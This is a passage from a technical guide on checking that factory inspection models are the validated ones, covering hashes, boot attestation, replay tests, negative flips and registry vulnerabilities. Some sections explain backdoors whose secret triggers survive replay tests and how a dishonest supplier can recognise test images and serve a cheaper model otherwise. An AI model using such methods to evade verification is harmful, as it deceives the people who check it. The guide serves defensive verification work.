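CoSAI recommends checking a model after download and ideally again just before the computer loads it from disk into memory. A nightly check of the disk is a useful addition. In the earlier example, a wrong file sat in a model server's folder from March to August. A check at load would block the file only in August, when the line is waiting to start, while a nightly check would find it in March. A nightly check alone can mislead, though, because the server may not have loaded the file on the disk.

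The program also needs to know which hash to expect. An allowlist is a list of approved hashes, and a simple one would contain every model that the company has ever approved. Like a plain signature check, it would accept both last year's engine and the engine for the other housing. Each entry should therefore name the line and the product as well as the hash:

- line 9, housing A: engine 4c1d…, settings 90fe…
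- line 9, housing B: engine e733…, settings 12ab…

With this list, the program rejects the old engine, as well as the engine for housing B when the line is casting housing A. It has to identify the product from the production schedule or a code on the part. If it relies on the recipe the operator selected, a wrong selection will pass the check because the engine will match the entry for that recipe. The list should also be stored on another computer, so that restoring a backup does not bring back an old list.

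Many factories already use allowlists for programs. Windows, for instance, can block any program that an administrator has not approved. An engine is usually a data file that an approved program opens, so these lists normally do not cover it.

The company must also decide what happens when a hash does not match. If the model guards a robot's cell, the robot should stop. On an inspection line, it may be enough to raise an alarm and set the parts aside until someone has checked the model, since staff have a reason to disable a check that stops the line for every harmless mismatch.

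### Secure boot and measured boot

An attacker with full control of a line computer can replace the inspection program, including its hash check. Secure boot makes this harder by checking the software that starts before the inspection program. The firmware, a program built into the main board, verifies the signature of the boot loader, and the boot loader then verifies the core of the operating system. The computer does not start software whose signature is missing or wrong.

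Secure boot usually ends with the operating system. The ninth plant's backup would start normally, because last year's operating system is genuine and nothing in the chain of checks covers the model. An engineer can extend the chain to the inspection program and the engine, but that takes extra work on each type of computer.

Measured boot blocks nothing and instead keeps a record that is hard to falsify. Each stage computes the hash of the next one and sends it to a security chip, usually a TPM (Trusted Platform Module). The chip stores the result in a register that software cannot set directly. Software can only add a measurement, and the chip then calculates:

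new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

A toy version shows how this works. Let the chip multiply the old value by 10, add the measurement, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 4 for the boot loader, 7 for the operating system and 2 for the engine:

- 0 × 10 + 4 = 4
- 4 × 10 + 7 = 47
- 47 × 10 + 2 = 472, which leaves a remainder of 84

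A different engine with the measurement 3 changes the final value to 85. In the toy version, an attacker could hide this change by adding one more measurement of 10, which brings the register back to 84. With a real hash, there is no known practical way to find such a measurement, and the register resets only when the computer restarts.

Measured boot does not include model files by default. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure other files when a program opens them, and an engineer can configure it to include the engine and the settings file.

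### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a server elsewhere can check these measurements. For the ninth plant it could work as follows:

1. The server sends the line computer a random number.
2. The security chip signs this number together with its register values. The signing key never leaves the chip.
3. The line computer returns the signature and a log of all the measurements.
4. The server checks the signature and repeats the calculation to confirm that the log matches the register values.
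5. It looks up the engine's hash in the registry, finds that it belongs to version 6, and raises an alarm because line 9 should be running version 7.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The server also needs a record of which chip is in which line computer, or an attacker could have a clean computer answer in place of the compromised one.

Even a correct answer shows only that the computer opened the right file. If the inspection program opens the engines for both housings at startup, the log will contain both hashes but will not show which engine produced the verdict on a given casting. To link them, the program would have to save the engine's hash, the recipe and the threshold with each verdict.

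Attestation also takes continual maintenance. A firmware or operating system update changes the measurements, so the company has to prepare new expected values for each type of line computer before installing the update. Otherwise the server will raise false alarms at all 12 plants.

A much simpler report works nearly as well for detecting accidental swaps. The inspection program can send the hash of its engine to a central server at every start, without a security chip. A compromised computer could send a false hash, but restoring a computer from an old backup would not normally falsify it. Accidental swaps are probably the more common problem in factories, so I would introduce the simple report first and add attestation where an attack could injure someone. The reporting program should be kept where restoring a backup can't remove it. If the backup predates the reports, the restored line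 will send none, so the server should raise an alarm when a report is missing.

### What older cameras and line computers cannot do

Older inspection devices lack some of the parts that these checks need.

| Device | Hash at load | Secure boot | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed smart camera | only if the maker built it in | only if the maker built it in | rarely |
| PC with older BIOS firmware | if the supplier updates the inspection software | no | rarely |
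| PC with newer UEFI firmware but no security chip | if the supplier updates the inspection software | yes | no |
| Recent PC with a security chip | if the supplier updates the inspection software | yes | yes, with a network connection to the server |

Some older PCs have a first-generation security chip, TPM 1.2, which relies on a hash method called SHA-1. Researchers have since broken SHA-1, so TPM 1.2 is a weak basis for a new system.

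The plant cannot install its own program to compute a hash on a closed smart camera, but a technician may be able to export the camera's inspection program to a laptop and hash it there. Some exports may include the current date, which changes the hash every time. The company can check for this by exporting the program twice on the day of validation and comparing the hashes. If they differ, or if the camera has no export function, replaying a set of reference images may be the only practical check.

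### A recall across the 12 plants

Suppose that two years later, the publisher of the ResNet-50 backbone (file hash beginning b7e2) announces a serious fault in it. By then the housing company uses three versions of its classifier. A system integrator built version 9 for plants 11 and 12 and did not say which backbone it used.

| Model version | Backbone hash in the registry | Lines in the registry |
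|---|---|---|
| 7 | b7e2… | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 |
| 8 | d05a… | 5, 8, 10 |
| 9 | empty | 11, 12 |

If the company saved the backbone's hash as a tag called "backbone_sha256", an engineer can search for it in MLflow with one command, using the full hash:

```
search_model_versions("tags.backbone_sha256 = 'b7e2...'")
```

The search returns version 7, which the registry assigns to seven lines. The registry records only what each line is supposed to run, so the engineer also checks the reports that the lines send at startup. These show that line 10 loaded a version 7 engine after a repair last month, which brings the number of lines running the faulty backbone to eight.

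Lines 11 and 12 are missing from the result because a search for a hash does not return records where that field is empty. An engineer in a hurry could take their absence as a sign that they are safe. The company has to list every version without a recorded parent and treat it as affected until somebody shows otherwise, which here brings the number of suspect lines to ten.

Lines 5 and 8 now run version 8, which is sound. If each line inspected 10,000 housings a day and ran the faulty version 7 for 100 days before the change, version 7 judged two million housings that may now be in customers' hands. To find them, the company needs the date of every model change on every line, so it has to keep the startup reports for as long as it might have to recall a housing.

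The search can also fail. According to MLflow, results may be inconsistent or incomplete if the program doing the search uses MLflow 2.21.0 or newer and the registry server runs an older version. Repackaging the same weights can also change the file's hash, as happened with the LibreYOLO copy of timm's weights. The company can reduce this problem by also recording a hash of the weights alone, without the file's metadata, but converting the weights for another software library can rearrange the numbers and change that hash too.

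### When nobody recorded the parent

The company can still try to identify the backbone of version 9 from its weights. If the integrator froze part of the backbone, those layers are identical to the ones in the public file, and a program can find the match in seconds. After full fine-tuning, no layer matches exactly, but the weights often stay close enough to their starting values to identify the right parent model among several candidates. Both checks need the fine-tuned weight file. A compiled engine is a poor substitute because the compiler has merged layers and may have rounded the weights.

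In the survey mentioned earlier, Ajibode and colleagues also asked the 95 developers, and 50 publishers of language models, how they find out which of their own models or applications are affected by a flawed parent model. Both groups relied more on testing the model's behaviour than on systematically tracing its dependencies. Testing works if the publisher has described the fault well enough to reproduce it, but if the fault is a backdoor with a secret trigger, the company would not know what to test.

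The same survey gives some idea of how incomplete the records are:

| Answer | Publishers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Have traced a model beyond its immediate parent | 27.9% | 31.4% |
| Find that information is scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Find that creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Check the base model by a manual audit or by inspecting the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

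In a survey of model publishers and developers, only 22 per cent of the publishers said they completely document more than 80 per cent of their models, and time pressure was the most common reason for gaps. About 7 per cent of invited publishers and 5 per cent of invited developers took part. People who answer a survey about documentation probably care about it more than most, so the true figures may be worse. There seems to be no comparable measurement for manufacturers or the integrators who supply them.

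### Bills of materials for AI

When the company buys a model, it can ask the supplier for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. A program can search such lists for a faulty component the way the engineer searched the registry.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance in May on the minimum contents of an SBOM for an AI system. The guidance groups the entries into seven clusters, including models, datasets, infrastructure and security. For each model, the SBOM should list the name, version, producer, hash and hash method, and describe how the software prepares the model's inputs. It should also record the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from.

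A description such as "Based on ResNet-50" is too vague for a recall because it does not identify which ResNet-50 file the supplier used. The guidance also provides for relationships between components, so a supplier can list the backbone as a separate component with its own hash and state that the finished model derives from it. The housing company should ask suppliers to list the backbone this way.

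The guidance was written for cybersecurity, and it leaves out much of what a quality engineer needs. It has no entry for a reject threshold, an acceptance report or the person who approved the model. Its operational measures include uptime and response time, but not the share of defects that the system catches. An SBOM can therefore supply only part of a registry entry.

More general guidance followed in July, when CISA and its partners in other countries updated their list for all software. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds the hash of each component. Under it, suppliers should also say whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. For version 9, the entry "backbone unknown" would have been much more useful than an empty field.

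The July document adds no entries for AI and refers readers to the G7 guidance. It also allows an SBOM to leave out files that contain no code. A supplier could argue that a weight file contains only numbers and omit it, even though it is the component that matters most to the plant. Buyers should therefore ask for the model entries explicitly in the purchase contract.

CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both machine-readable. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and a field for a component's ancestors. SPDX has had a section for AI since version 3.0 and can record that one component descends from another. With either format, the supplier still has to know what to enter in the fields.

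An SBOM can also describe the wrong stage of the model. CISA's list includes the stage at which the supplier generated the SBOM, such as before or after the build. An SBOM that the integrator generated from the ONNX file contains no hashes for the engines at plants 11 and 12. CISA recommends a new SBOM for each new version or build, so each plant would have to list its own engine in a new SBOM.

Both documents are voluntary. CISA notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but a plant may still have to negotiate access to it. The G7 group also warns that an SBOM is not enough by itself and must be connected to tools that search for known vulnerabilities. According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity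 agency, the G7 guidance will probably change as the technology develops.

### Security flaws in the registry itself

An attacker who controls the registry can change a model and its record together. Researchers found three serious flaws in MLflow that became public in 2026.

The most direct flaw let a user overwrite files that belonged to someone else. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026), MLflow did not check permissions for one method of uploading large files in parts. The flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, affects servers that themselves handle the stored model files, and the attacker needs an ordinary account. On such a server, a trainee's stolen password could have been enough to replace version 7 for all 12 plants without creating a new version.

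The second flaw was a default password. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a configuration file contained fixed login details, which an attacker could use to run code with administrator rights. A researcher reported the flaw in October 2025, and the advisory appeared in February 2026.

Attackers have already used the third. MLflow can send notifications to a web address, and a function for testing such an address worked without a login. The function checked the original address but then followed redirects to others, so an outsider could reach internal services and read their replies (MITRE, *CVE-2026-64849*, 2026). On 20 August 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were using the flaw to steal credentials. With the right credentials, an attacker could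 then replace model files in the company's cloud storage.

Version 3.15.0 fixed the third flaw, and the advisory on the default password lists 3.16.1 as the fixed version. For the upload flaw, OSV lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists 3.10.1 as affected. A company that runs 3.16.1 or later should have all three fixes.

Updating MLflow does not protect against flaws that are still unknown. If the approved hashes are stored only as MLflow tags, an attacker with administrator rights can replace both the ONNX file and its hash, and every line will accept the replacement. The quality department should therefore keep the list of approved hashes in a separate system with different passwords, or sign it with a key that the registry server cannot use. The line computers should take their expected hashes from that list.

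## Testing whether the running model still behaves as validated

Some plants cannot run a hash check because they have no access to the model file. A closed smart camera may not export its model, and a supplier's server returns only verdicts. Even on an ordinary line computer, a flipped bit can change the copy of the model in memory while the file on disk remains correct. In all these cases, the housing company can still run the model on photographs with known validated results and check whether the new results match.

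### Replaying a reference image set

On the day of the acceptance test, an engineer saves 1,000 photographs from the ninth line as its reference image set, along with the score and verdict the validated model gave each one. The inspection program later runs the same photographs again, for instance at every shift change, and compares the new results with the saved ones. Shin measured 18 milliseconds per image for a ResNet-50 on a Jetson board, and at that speed a replay takes 18 seconds.

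How much the replay covers depends on the set-up:

- The set should contain the photographs as the camera delivered them. The program then has to resize and crop them again, so the replay also tests the preprocessing.
- The photographs should go through the inspection program that is already running. A second copy, started only for the test, would load the model afresh from the disk and miss a change in memory.
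- The expected results should be on another computer, so that restoring a backup cannot bring back old ones.
- The comparison should include scores as well as verdicts. A new threshold changes verdicts but no scores, while a new model can change every score without changing a single verdict.

### Exact match or tolerance

An engine normally repeats its own outputs exactly if the computer and software stay the same, so the company can require every score to match to the last digit. Another model would almost certainly fail within the first few photographs, because two networks rarely produce the same score to seven decimal places, such as 0.0312847. The program has to save the scores unrounded, because many different models would give a clean casting a score that rounds to 0.00.

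Outputs from different computers can't be expected to match exactly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, which should equal 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 graphics card returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0, so a comparison across such cards needs a tolerance.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to set a tolerance for language models that also applies to vision models. The company runs the approved model on every type of computer it accepts, records how far the outputs differ, and raises an alarm only for differences outside that range. If the 12 engines differ by at most 0.004 on the day of acceptance, a tolerance of 0.005 would be reasonable.

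A wide tolerance can hide a real change. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of graphics card for one of their models, the normal range became so wide that they had trouble detecting the smallest deviation they tested. It is therefore better to use a wide tolerance only after a repair that changes the hardware, or when comparing one plant with another.

*Hawkeye* may eventually make tolerances less necessary. It reproduces matrix multiplications from three generations of NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on a CPU, as long as the user knows which GPU ran the original computation. It succeeded in every test, but the tests covered only matrix multiplication and did not include INT8, so it cannot yet reproduce a full run of an INT8 engine.

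### Real parts under the camera

A replay skips the camera, so it cannot reveal a smeared lens. To detect one, the company needs a tray of real castings with known defects, which an operator passes through the station at the start of a shift.

| Fault | Does a replay reveal it? | Do reference parts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model after a repair | yes, if it compares scores | only if the scores or verdicts change clearly |
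| Threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.70 | if a photograph scores in between | if a part scores in between |
| Dirty lens, failing lamp or shifted camera | no | if the scores change clearly |
| Reject arm that no longer moves | no | yes |

A casting lies a little differently under the camera each time, so no two pictures of it are exactly the same. Ferrari and colleagues' acceptance test uses repeated passes to account for this variation. The housing company could pass each reference casting under the camera 20 times on the day of validation to measure the normal spread of that casting's scores.

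Over time, castings also rust, pick up oil and get damaged, and a crack full of grease looks different from a fresh one. An operator can handle perhaps 20 castings at the start of a shift, whereas the other test can use 1,000 stored photographs. The two tests therefore work best together.

### How many images it takes

The number of images matters most when a camera or server returns only "good" or "defective". Let *d* be the disagreement rate, the share of images for which the changed model gives a different verdict. A single randomly chosen image then fails to show the change with a chance of 1 − *d*. If the images are independent, all *n* of them fail to show it with a chance of (1 − *d*)ⁿ, so

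chance of noticing the change = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* = 0.5 per cent and 1,000 images, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. With 100 images it is 39 per cent, and with 20 reference castings it is less than 10 per cent.

In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) measured *d* for 270 altered copies of image classifiers, including ResNet-50. The last two columns of the table show the formula applied to their averages for ordinary images.

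| Change to the model | Labels that changed | Chance of noticing, 100 images | Chance of noticing, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 21% | 91% |
| Retraining to misjudge one chosen image | 0.86% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Up to five flipped bits | 2.33% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Backdoor trained into the whole network | 6.44% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Removal of the smallest weights | 11.61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
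| Rounding the weights to 4–8 bits | 21.09% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These chances are somewhat optimistic. Each row averages mild and drastic changes, so the chance of noticing a mild one is lower than the average shown. The last row, for example, includes rounding to 4 bits, which alters a network far more than rounding to 8 bits. The classifiers also had dozens to a thousand classes, and a model with two classes will probably change its prediction less often.

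The formula also assumes that the images differ from one another. A thousand photographs of the same ten castings test the model little better than one photograph of each. The company can raise *d* by including castings that scored close to the threshold, since those verdicts change most easily.

### What a second acceptance test can tell

The company could instead repeat the acceptance test with new castings. But a pass only means that the model is probably good enough, and a different model can also pass.

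The test also leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many defects the model misses. If the model misses a share *p* of defects, the chance that it catches all 300 defective castings in a test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.99 per cent, so if the model does catch all 300, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of defects. For any test without misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of defective parts. Krishnaraj and Chopade's system caught all 104 defective needles, but by the exact calculation it could still miss up to 2.8 per cent at the same confidence level.

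If the validated model misses 0.1 per cent of defects and its accidental replacement misses 0.5 per cent, the replacement's chance of passing the test is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22 per cent. The validated model's chance is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent, so it fails about one test in four. The company therefore cannot reliably tell from a pass or a fail which model it is running.

To show with a test of this kind that a model misses no more than 0.1 per cent of defects, the company would need to test about 3,000 defective castings without a miss. At 100 a day, collecting them would take a month. Replaying 300 stored photographs and comparing the new scores with the stored ones would reveal the replacement in seconds, because nearly all 300 scores would differ.

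### Equal accuracy with different decisions

Some engineers will compare the accuracy of the old and new models on the same images. McNemar's test is the usual statistical method for this. It ignores all images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and looks only at the rest. In this example, both models get 960 of 1,000 images right:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
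| **Old model right** | 940 | 20 |
| **Old model wrong** | 20 | 20 |

With *b* new errors and *c* corrected ones, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (20 − 20)² ÷ 40 = 0

A value above 3.84 would indicate a real difference in accuracy at the usual 95 per cent level. The value here is zero, the lowest possible, even though the new model decided differently on 40 images, or 4 per cent. On a line that inspects 10,000 housings a day, that would be 400 changed decisions. The test does not detect these changes because it is designed only to compare how often the models are right. For the INT8 conversion in which Rane counted 114 new errors and 102 corrected ones, the statistic is only 0.67.

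Accuracy can also stay the same while the errors become more serious. The 20 corrected images might all be good castings that the old model rejected, and the 20 new errors might all be cracks that the new model misses. The company should therefore do the calculation separately for defective and good castings. In this example, it would find 20 new errors and no corrections among the defective castings, which gives a statistic of 20.

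### Negative flips between versions

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The paper compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the ImageNet photographs, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent. If half of these disagreements are negative flips, switching networks turns 5.2 per cent of all decisions from right to wrong without changing overall accuracy.

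A much better model still causes some negative flips. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, the new model misclassified about 3 per cent of the photographs after AlexNet had classified them correctly. After a similar swap on an inspection line, a quality manager would see a large overall improvement, even though a kind of crack that the line had always caught might now reach customers.

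The same paper proposes training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one got right. With a smaller network, this cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and hardly changed the error rate. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut them to 1.70 per cent but needed about 16 times as many weights, making it too slow for most line computers.

Negative flips are more common when a model also has to learn new categories, as it does when a plant adds a defect type. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on ImageNet in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). After ordinary retraining with additional categories, 9.15 per cent of the images from the original categories flipped from right to wrong. Their method, which protects the original categories during training, reduced this to about 6 per cent.

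Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a warning sign of which answers an update is likely to break. The model's own confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparisons between the old and new versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics. No sign was best for every task, and combining several rarely helped. This is a reason for a plant to measure the flips on its own photographs instead of trying to predict them.

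### Equally good models that behave differently

Two models can also have the same accuracy in testing and then behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace this to underspecification. Many different models can do equally well on the training data and the test, and chance determines which one training produces.

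Researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent and varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7 per cent and varied by about 2.4 points. A model's rank on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. Even on ordinary photographs, any two models gave different labels about 16 per cent of the time.

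A later study is closer to what the housing company does. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) took networks with ImageNet weights, gave them a new last layer and fine-tuned them on medical images. They did this 50 times for each of 20 combinations of network and image collection, varying only the new layer's starting values. Only two of the 1,000 models were statistically worse than the best in their group.

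Yet the 50 models gave conflicting answers on 1.2 per cent of blood cell images with one type of network, and on 50 per cent of breast ultrasound images with another. An image counts as conflicting if even one model differs from the others, so the second figure does not mean that two given models disagree half the time.

In one of the ultrasound groups, accuracy varied by up to 16 per cent, but the test could not show that any model was really worse than the best. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for error rates that extends the calculation for 300 castings to tests with some errors. For example, one miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

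If the central team loses its weight file and retrains with the same script and photographs, it will get a different model unless it also holds every source of randomness fixed. The new model may well be just as good, but the validation report describes the lost one, and a replay would show that many scores have changed.

### Images chosen to react to changed weights

Ordinary photographs are not very sensitive to small changes in a network, so researchers have designed images that are. The first method came from He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*. It starts with an ordinary picture and calculates how strongly the model's outputs would react to a tiny change in each weight:

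sensitivity = sum over all outputs and weights of (change in output ÷ change in weight)²

The program then adjusts the pixels step by step to increase this sum and stops before the picture looks unnatural. One picture is often not enough, because a weight has no effect on the output when the part of the network behind it is inactive. The program therefore makes about 100 such pictures and selects a few that together activate as much of the network as possible.

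He and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of alteration. Three of their results, based only on the top label that the altered network returned, give an idea of how well it worked:

- For a face recognition network with a backdoor, one image revealed the change 94.1 per cent of the time and two did so 99.8 per cent of the time.
- For a traffic sign network that an attacker had trained to misread stop signs, two images were almost always enough. Two ordinary photographs revealed the change only 10.6 per cent of the time.
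- For a network compressed from 32 to 8 bits, one image worked half the time and ten worked 99.96 per cent of the time.

The method does not distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so the company would have to make new images for each version. It also requires access to the original weights.

Later measurements were less favourable. Hoque and colleagues tested the 2018 method and four newer ones on their 270 altered models. The label changed 13 per cent of the time for images from the 2018 method and 7.1 per cent of the time for ordinary images. For four of the six kinds of change, the 2018 method's images did slightly worse than ordinary ones. The best newer method reached 49 per cent. At that rate, 7 images are enough for a 99 per cent chance of detecting a change, compared with 63 ordinary images.

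This saving matters little on the company's own lines, where a computer can run 1,000 ordinary photographs in seconds. Sensitive images would be more useful for testing a remote service that charges for every request, but a dishonest supplier could recognise them. Hoque and colleagues prove that the more sensitive a set of test images is compared with ordinary ones, the easier it is to recognise. The supplier can make a few altered copies of the model, run each incoming picture through them, and treat the picture as a test if its label changes easily. It then answers the tests with the original model and everything else with a cheaper one.

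In experiments, a supplier that knew the method could recognise 96 to 100 per cent of the test images. With this filter in place, a tester needed at least 2,589 sensitive images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing ten changed labels. The 2018 method required about 151,000, but only 221 ordinary images were enough for the same result.

### Checking a model on a supplier's server

Most recent research on checking remote services deals with language models, and some evidence suggests that the checks are necessary. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies that host the open language model Kimi K2. Some hosts' versions matched the reference version by only 61 to 72 per cent on a rough measure of how the model used software tools.

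Language models are hard to check because they normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can have many correct answers. Several methods compare the statistics of many answers. They can detect a completely different model but often fail when the provider has only reduced the model's precision:

- *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested a method of this kind on smaller models with reduced precision. It detected the change less than 20 per cent of the time. With larger models, a provider could escape detection by sending only some of the requests to a different model.
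- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that was better than two older ones at detecting a full replacement. None of the three reliably detected 8-bit versions of the Gemma and Mistral models.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary questions, with one answer to each, and measures how likely the claimed model would have been to give those answers.
- *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) combines the results of many test questions, so that a few revealing ones are enough even if the provider recognises the others.

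Other methods need the provider's cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers, so that more than 98 per cent of the words and word fragments match exactly. Their method detects a reduction to 4-bit precision within 300 words and word fragments. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a small summary of the model's internal values with each answer. Ong and colleagues report that this detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests, but Karvonen and colleagues say its fixed tolerance misses small changes such as reduced precision.

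*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a check for image generators. The model's owner supplies prompts that should give a recognisable result only with the genuine model. Of these studies, only *The Fingerprinting Paradox* and *VerIDeep* tested image classifiers, and neither used factory images.

Detecting a changed model is easier for a plant than for users of language models, because an inspection classifier's output involves no random sampling. The housing company can send its reference photographs to the supplier every week and compare the scores, allowing for small differences in case the supplier uses several types of processor. This should reveal nearly any update that an honest supplier forgot to announce. The contract should require the service to return scores, since verdicts alone reveal much less.

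A dishonest supplier could save the answers to the reference photographs and return them whenever the same files arrive. To prevent this, the company needs a copy of the validated model so that it can calculate the expected results for new production photographs and never has to send the same photograph twice.

### Why a replay does not expose a backdoor

If the validated model already had a backdoor, the recorded results came from the backdoored model, and every replay will match them. Adding photographs does not help unless one contains the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret.

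If someone swaps a clean model for a backdoored one, a replay may reveal the change. In measurements by Hoque and colleagues, a trained backdoor changed 6.4 per cent of the labels even on ordinary images. But a replay can't show whether the new model is dangerous, and an engineer who sees the same accuracy as before may accept it as a harmless update. A backdoor in an extra branch of the network can leave every score unchanged until the trigger appears, so the company has to rely on the file's hash to detect the swap.

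### Telling a swap from drift

When the reject rate on the ninth line rises from 4 to 7 per cent, the model may be the wrong one, or the model may be right and something else may have changed. Gradual changes in parts or lighting are called drift. A new sand supplier can make the castings rougher, and an ageing lamp can make them look darker. The stored photographs and the reference parts together narrow down the cause:

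| Replay of stored photographs | Reference parts | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| results unchanged | results unchanged | the castings |
| results unchanged | results changed | camera, lens, lighting or the position of the part |
| results changed | changed or unchanged | model, settings or software |

How quickly results change is a poor guide to the cause. A model swap usually changes them overnight, but so does a new lamp, and a supplier who retrains a model every month can shift them as slowly as dust building up on a lens. Two causes can also coincide. If a technician replaces both the camera and the computer during one repair, the company should first correct whatever the replay reveals and then run the reference parts again.

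A matching replay also doesn't show how the model handles pictures from a new camera, because all the stored photographs came from the old one. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease, changing only the random starting values, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than in the standard test. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared the predicted probabilities of disease with how often the disease was present. The two copies' probabilities were off by nearly the same amounts for the familiar cameras but by clearly different amounts for the new one. After changing a camera, the company therefore has to photograph castings with known defects and check the model's verdicts, even if the replay matches to the last digit.

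## Which changes call for a new validation

A new camera calls for a test with real castings, while an operating system patch may need only a replay of stored photographs. The two changes affect different links in the chain from casting to verdict:

casting → photograph → prepared image → score → verdict

A change to one link in the chain can affect that link and every later one, but not the earlier ones. The smallest adequate test therefore starts with an input that the change cannot have affected and runs through to the verdict.

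| Change | First link it can affect | Smallest adequate test |
|---|---|---|
| Edited threshold | verdict | apply the new threshold to the saved scores from the acceptance test |
| Driver or library update | prepared image | replay the reference image set and require identical scores |
| Rebuilt engine | score | run the acceptance test photographs and examine every changed verdict |
| New weights, same backbone | score | acceptance test with unused photographs, plus the old ones to find negative flips |
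| New backbone | score | the same test, a newly chosen threshold, and images with chalk, rust and other oddities |
| New camera or lamp | photograph | pass castings with known defects under the camera several times |
| New product variant | casting | full acceptance test with good and defective castings of the new variant |
| Security notice about a parent model | none | a new test for the published fault on every affected model version |

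If the shift supervisor lowers the threshold, the company only has to count the extra false rejects. If the supervisor raises it, the company has to count the defective housings that score between the old and the new threshold. With saved scores this takes a minute, and the company would have caught the move from 0.50 to 0.70 the same evening. The saved scores are a fair guide only as long as the reference castings still give their usual results, because an ageing lamp also shifts scores.

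If a driver update leaves every score identical to the last digit, the company has little reason to repeat the acceptance test. If even one score differs, it should treat the update like a rebuilt engine. Updating TensorRT normally requires rebuilding the engine anyway.

A model with new weights needs to be validated on photographs that nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions. Suppose the central team retrains the model 20 times and every version misses 2 per cent of defects. Each version has a 13 per cent chance of passing a test that requires it to catch all 100 defective castings. If the versions' misses are unrelated, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one version passes. A team that keeps testing new versions on the same 100 castings will probably get a pass without improving the model.

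A new backbone may rely on different shortcuts from the old one, so earlier tests with chalk marks don't apply to it. Its scores may also be spread differently between 0 and 1, in which case the old threshold would be arbitrary. Since all 12 plants would eventually receive the new backbone, the company should run it at one plant for a few weeks first.

A new lamp of the same type is supposed to restore the old picture, and 20 reference castings can show whether it does. A different camera requires the full test with castings. If the old camera still works, the technician should photograph the same castings with both cameras before removing the old one. Comparing the two sets of scores will show which defects have become harder to see.

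The main difficulty with a new product variant is the shortage of defective parts. If a plant casts 500 of the new housings a day and 1 per cent are defective, it needs 60 production days to collect 300 defective ones. Until then, people have to inspect the new variant alongside the model.

A security notice differs from the other cases because nothing on the line has changed, so repeating the old acceptance test would give the same result. The company needs to test with images that show the published fault, such as castings with the kind of mark that confuses the backbone. If the notice warns of a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the company should replace the backbone.

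### When quality inspection falls outside the high-risk rules

Some changes also have legal consequences, depending on what the model does. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. For AI in regulated products such as machines, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two conditions, and a system is high-risk only if it meets both:

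- It is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product.
- The law on that product requires an independent body to assess it, or the manufacturer to apply official standards in place of that assessment.

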